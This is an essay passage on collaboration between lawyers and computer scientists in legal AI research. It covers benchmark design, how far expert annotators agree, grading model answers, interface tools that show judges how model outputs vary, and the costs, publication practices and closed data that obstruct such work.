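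LegalBench sorts its tasks by the steps American law students learn: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. It has separate categories for interpretation and for understanding legal rhetoric. In one task, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods, or the common law applies. The correct answer is the UCC, but to get credit for analysis as well, the model must explain that a bike is a good. Earlier research had pointed out that an explanation can be free of errors and still be unsatisfactory in legal work because it states a conclusion without showing how the facts lead to it.

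Letting lawyers choose the tasks did not produce a balanced test of judging. Almost three-quarters of the tasks are about interpretation, many of which involve identifying the type of clause in a contract, and most of the law is American. The project team wanted to add longer documents and other legal systems, but the LegalBench web page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, still lists 162 tasks.

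Working with one institution can reveal needs that an open call misses. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes search tools that researchers built with New Jersey's public defender office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Through frequent meetings, the researchers learned about constraints missing from existing datasets, and the office learned what AI could and could not do for it. The resulting task is closer to real work, though it may suit other offices less well.

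The next step is to find the cases. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes court records scattered across jurisdictions and commercial databases, many of them blurry scans. Software that reads a scanned trial transcript may mix line numbers into the text or attribute a prosecutor's words to someone else. Computer scientists can improve the software, while a lawyer will notice if the most similar case in the collection is no longer good law and will insist on recording each ruling's date, court and later history.

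Legal datasets built without legal experts can be unreliable. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) describes an inspection of two English-language datasets that researchers use to test legal search. Many queries were paired with passages that were labeled relevant but had nothing to do with them. The datasets' creators had explained that involving legal experts would have taken too much time and money. On such a test, a good search tool would score lower for leaving out an irrelevant case.

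### Is more data enough?

Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that recording only who won a case, the easiest thing to record, discards much of what lawyers use. Suppose a landlord lost a claim about a scratched floor because he had no evidence of its earlier condition. That ruling would be of little help to a later tenant whose landlord has dated photographs, even if the scratches are identical. A dataset that records only "tenant won" leaves out why the first landlord lost, and adding more cases in the same format would not supply the reason.

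Some older systems kept more of the argument. HYPO, a program for American trade secrets law, described each case by the features that favoured one side or the other, and argued in three steps. In the deposit dispute, it would work roughly like this:

1. The tenant cites the sofa ruling, the precedent that shares the most features with her case.
2. The landlord distinguishes it, because a mat would have prevented the chair marks, and cites a different case that a landlord won.
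3. The tenant distinguishes the landlord's case.

Systems that needed experts to code the features of every case by hand were expensive. Santosh and colleagues want language models to do much of the coding and legal experts to supply the concepts that organise it.

Current language models can write all three steps without anyone coding features, so the claim that a model needs this structure built in is weaker than it was in 2024. The structure is still valuable for testing, because researchers can use a list of the features that matter in deposit disputes to determine which facts should change a model's ruling and which should not. They can't get that list from unlabelled judgments alone, however many they collect.

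### When the experts disagree

Researchers usually score a model against labels from legal experts, who often disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the question. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), experts read a passage and the document it cites, and decided whether the citation fitted. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), they decided whether a French court had applied an article of law without naming it. *LegalBench.PT* (2025) had people answer questions about Portuguese law. In the other three studies in the table, experts graded exam answers (*LEXam*, 2025), translations of Swiss legal texts (*SwiLTra-Bench*, 2025), and simplified texts for whether they kept their legal meaning (*JUDGEBERT*, 2025).

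| Study | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Is this Citation on Point?* | 3 | 90% on one of its datasets |
| *LEXam* | 3 | Correlation of 0.70 |
| *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* | 2 | 66.6% (kappa 0.33) |
| *LegalBench.PT* | 2 per group of questions | 62.4% |
| *SwiLTra-Bench* | 2 per text | Alpha 0.56 for laws, 0.41 for summaries of rulings |
| *JUDGEBERT* | 5 | Alpha 0.10 |

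The measures differ, so the rows do not form a strict ranking. A correlation shows whether graders prefer the same answers, even if one of them marks more harshly. Kappa and alpha discount agreement by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The French annotators chose between yes and no, and would have agreed about half the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their 66.6% agreement is (0.666 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

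The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because all three analysts rated only ten citations in each dataset, and many of the bad citations were probably easy to spot, since the researchers had made them by altering good ones. The low figures can also mislead, as the graders of the Swiss translations gave identical scores almost half the time and were within 30 points of each other 92% of the time.

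LegalBench avoids disagreement over answers by excluding questions on which "reasonable minds may differ", and so excludes hard cases. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) had a senior specialist settle each disagreement between annotators. This is more careful than many legal NLP studies, which use a single annotator or do not report agreement at all. But under this method a model can lose a point for giving an answer that a trained lawyer also gave. The specialist's opinion is better informed, but it does not have the legal authority that allows an appeal court to settle a disagreement between two judges.

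The French study treats its 339 disputed cases as signs of real uncertainty in the law, and compares them to Hart's penumbra. This is the better approach for research on judging. If six lawyers out of ten think chair marks are ordinary wear, a model that reports 60% confidence describes legal opinion better than one that reports certainty either way. Polling ten lawyers on every question is expensive, but with only two, researchers can separate agreed cases from disputed ones and report a model's results on each. Koenecke and colleagues add that if experts cannot agree on how to apply a label, the legal concept behind it may be unclear. A legal scholar could therefore write an article about a label that a computer scientist might discard as noise.

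### Judging what the model writes

Koenecke and colleagues consider checking a model's output the hardest and most important part of the work. Users will usually notice if a collection has no cases from their state, but they may miss an error in a fluent answer. Similarly, a program with a faulty formula can run for years before anyone questions its results.

Legal experts can say what a good answer must contain even when they disagree about the conclusion. For *PLawBench* (2026), 39 Chinese legal practitioners and doctoral candidates wrote questions based on real documents. The scoring guides reward sound analysis and do not require one correct result. Computer scientists can then try to make the grading cheaper. *LEXam* compared a group of model graders with each of three experts in turn, measuring which came closer to the average of the other two experts. The models were closer on 34 to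 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. This supports using them to mark exams, but the comparison favours them because combining several graders evens out individual quirks and brings the result closer to the consensus. A grader that always stays close to the consensus may also undervalue an unusual argument that is right.

*Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining* (2026) proposes dividing the work among legal experts, computer scientists and machines, with computer scientists responsible for automated evaluation. Lawyers should share that responsibility, because someone has to decide whether omitting a precedent is worse than misquoting one, and the scoring program will apply that decision thousands of times.

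### Showing judges how answers vary

*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, is a collaboration between a legal scholar and two computer scientists at Harvard. They propose "AI-resilient law", meaning legal practice that gains from AI without letting it distort outcomes unintentionally. They attribute part of the problem in courts to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model. That answer can anchor a judge's thinking, and the judge doesn't see the other answers the model might have given.

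Their alternative is ChainForge, a free program that sends several versions of a question to several models as many times as the user wants. It saves the questions and answers in one dated file that anyone can reopen. A research version also highlights matching sentences in the same colour, so a judge can see what thirty answers have in common without remembering them all.

The team used it in March 2025 to repeat Judge Newsom's question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. GPT-4's answer was yes eight times out of ten and leaned towards yes the other two times. The answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. Newsom had used Gemini's predecessor, Bard, which Google replaced three months before the court published its ruling.

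A judge who had seen those twenty answers side by side would have known that the result depended on the model. The display is less helpful when all the answers agree, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Nielsen and colleagues warn that people tend to confuse consistency with correctness, and share the general doubts about using models to interpret legal texts. They demonstrated the program themselves but did not test whether it changes judges' decisions. The program could make it easier for a judge to try fifty wordings and quote the most convenient answer, so a court that allowed it should require her to publish the whole file.

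They suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where the models may also be most likely to fail. If so, showing judges conflicting answers would be most useful for giving them a reason to stop asking the model and return to the parties' arguments.

### Checking what developers claim

A team of lawyers and computer scientists in the COHUBICOL project spent about nine months examining legal technology from the outside. They studied 30 examples, including commercial products, academic papers and datasets. Their *Typology of Legal Technologies* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022) records what the developers claim each system does, the evidence they give, its intended users, and whether it supports a human decision or replaces one.

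The team then assessed how the system might change "legal effect", by which they mean what an act accomplishes in law, as when a judge hands down a judgment or two parties sign a contract. A search engine's ranking determines which precedents a lawyer reads, and so which arguments reach the judge, even though the search engine has no power to decide a case. Identifying this influence takes a computer scientist who understands the ranking and a lawyer who knows how the results are used.

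The project put evidence for developers' claims ahead of the more familiar topics of bias and explainability. Diver and colleagues reason that nobody can sensibly discuss a system's bias before knowing what it does. This order suits a court considering a purchase. If a company says its tool resolves disputes 20% faster, the court should first ask which disputes, compared with what, and who measured it.

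The method relies on public information, so it can show that a claim lacks published support but not that the claim is false. The team described the method just before ChatGPT's release and did not plan to keep the entries up to date. The questions apply equally well to newer tools, but someone would have to research the answers for those tools.

### Money, journals and closed data

Expert time is costly, though not always prohibitively so. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of legal research on Canadian cases, cost about 6,000 Canadian dollars for data collection and expert evaluation of the answers. Larger projects need far more. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the authorities a model cites support its claims, starting with 250 questions and three answers to each. It estimates that legal review could add 20 to 40 minutes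 per difficult item. If a fifth of the 750 answers were difficult, reviewing those alone would add 50 to 100 hours.

Earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples for training, whereas a current language model needs only a few or none, so experts can spend their time writing new tests. But each new model's open-ended answers still need grading.

The two fields also publish differently. Computer scientists mostly write short papers for annual conferences, while American legal scholars write long articles for journals that students edit. Reviewers from one field may be unable to check the other field's half of a joint paper. Organisers created the CS&Law conference partly for this reason. According to *SoK* (2025), it accepts only work that combines rigorous technical reasoning with rigorous legal analysis, leaving existing journals and conferences to publish papers that merely apply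 one field to the other. The conference gives joint research an audience that can check all of it, but a young researcher still has to impress a hiring committee in one department or the other.

Models also change faster than law journals publish. By June 2025, *Generative Misinterpretation* was online but not yet published in a journal, and the newest model it tested was already a year old. Posting drafts early helps. Publishing each experiment in a form that others can rerun, such as a ChainForge file, would help more, because the question about the trampoline will still be useful after the models that answered it are obsolete. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) likewise recommends attaching the model's version and settings to every published result.

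Closed data may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Law firms hold the documents that would make the most realistic tests, but they owe their clients confidentiality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) finds that many benchmarks with expert assessments of legal work come from industry and are not fully public. A court that sees a vendor's advertised score cannot check the questions behind it. Courts have some power to change this, because they could refuse to buy a tool unless independent researchers may test it.

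### Could collaboration make bad systems respectable?

Someone who thinks no machine should decide cases might object to this joint work. If law professors help build a test and a model does well on it, the company selling the model can say that it meets lawyers' own standards. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues state that LegalBench is not meant to show whether machines should replace lawyers, but a ranking that reduces the benchmark to one percentage omits that warning.

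Collaborators can reply that companies will build and sell these systems anyway, and that the tests will be worse without lawyers. The search datasets full of irrelevant passages support the second point. Researchers can also work on legal AI without approving of every use of it. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, call for joint research but are sceptical of judges using AI even to find and summarise cases, because sifting the material is part of how a judge forms a view. They see the most promise in tools for lawyers.

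The reply is convincing for research that tests a system, but less so for research that helps to build one. A model for deciding tenancy disputes might be impossible to build without a court's files and lawyers' labels, so refusing to supply them could stop the project. Legal scholars who are asked to help should therefore consider whether anyone ought to build the system before they discuss how to label its data. If they join, both sides could agree in writing which results would lead them to advise courts against using it, and commit to publishing those results whoever funds the study.
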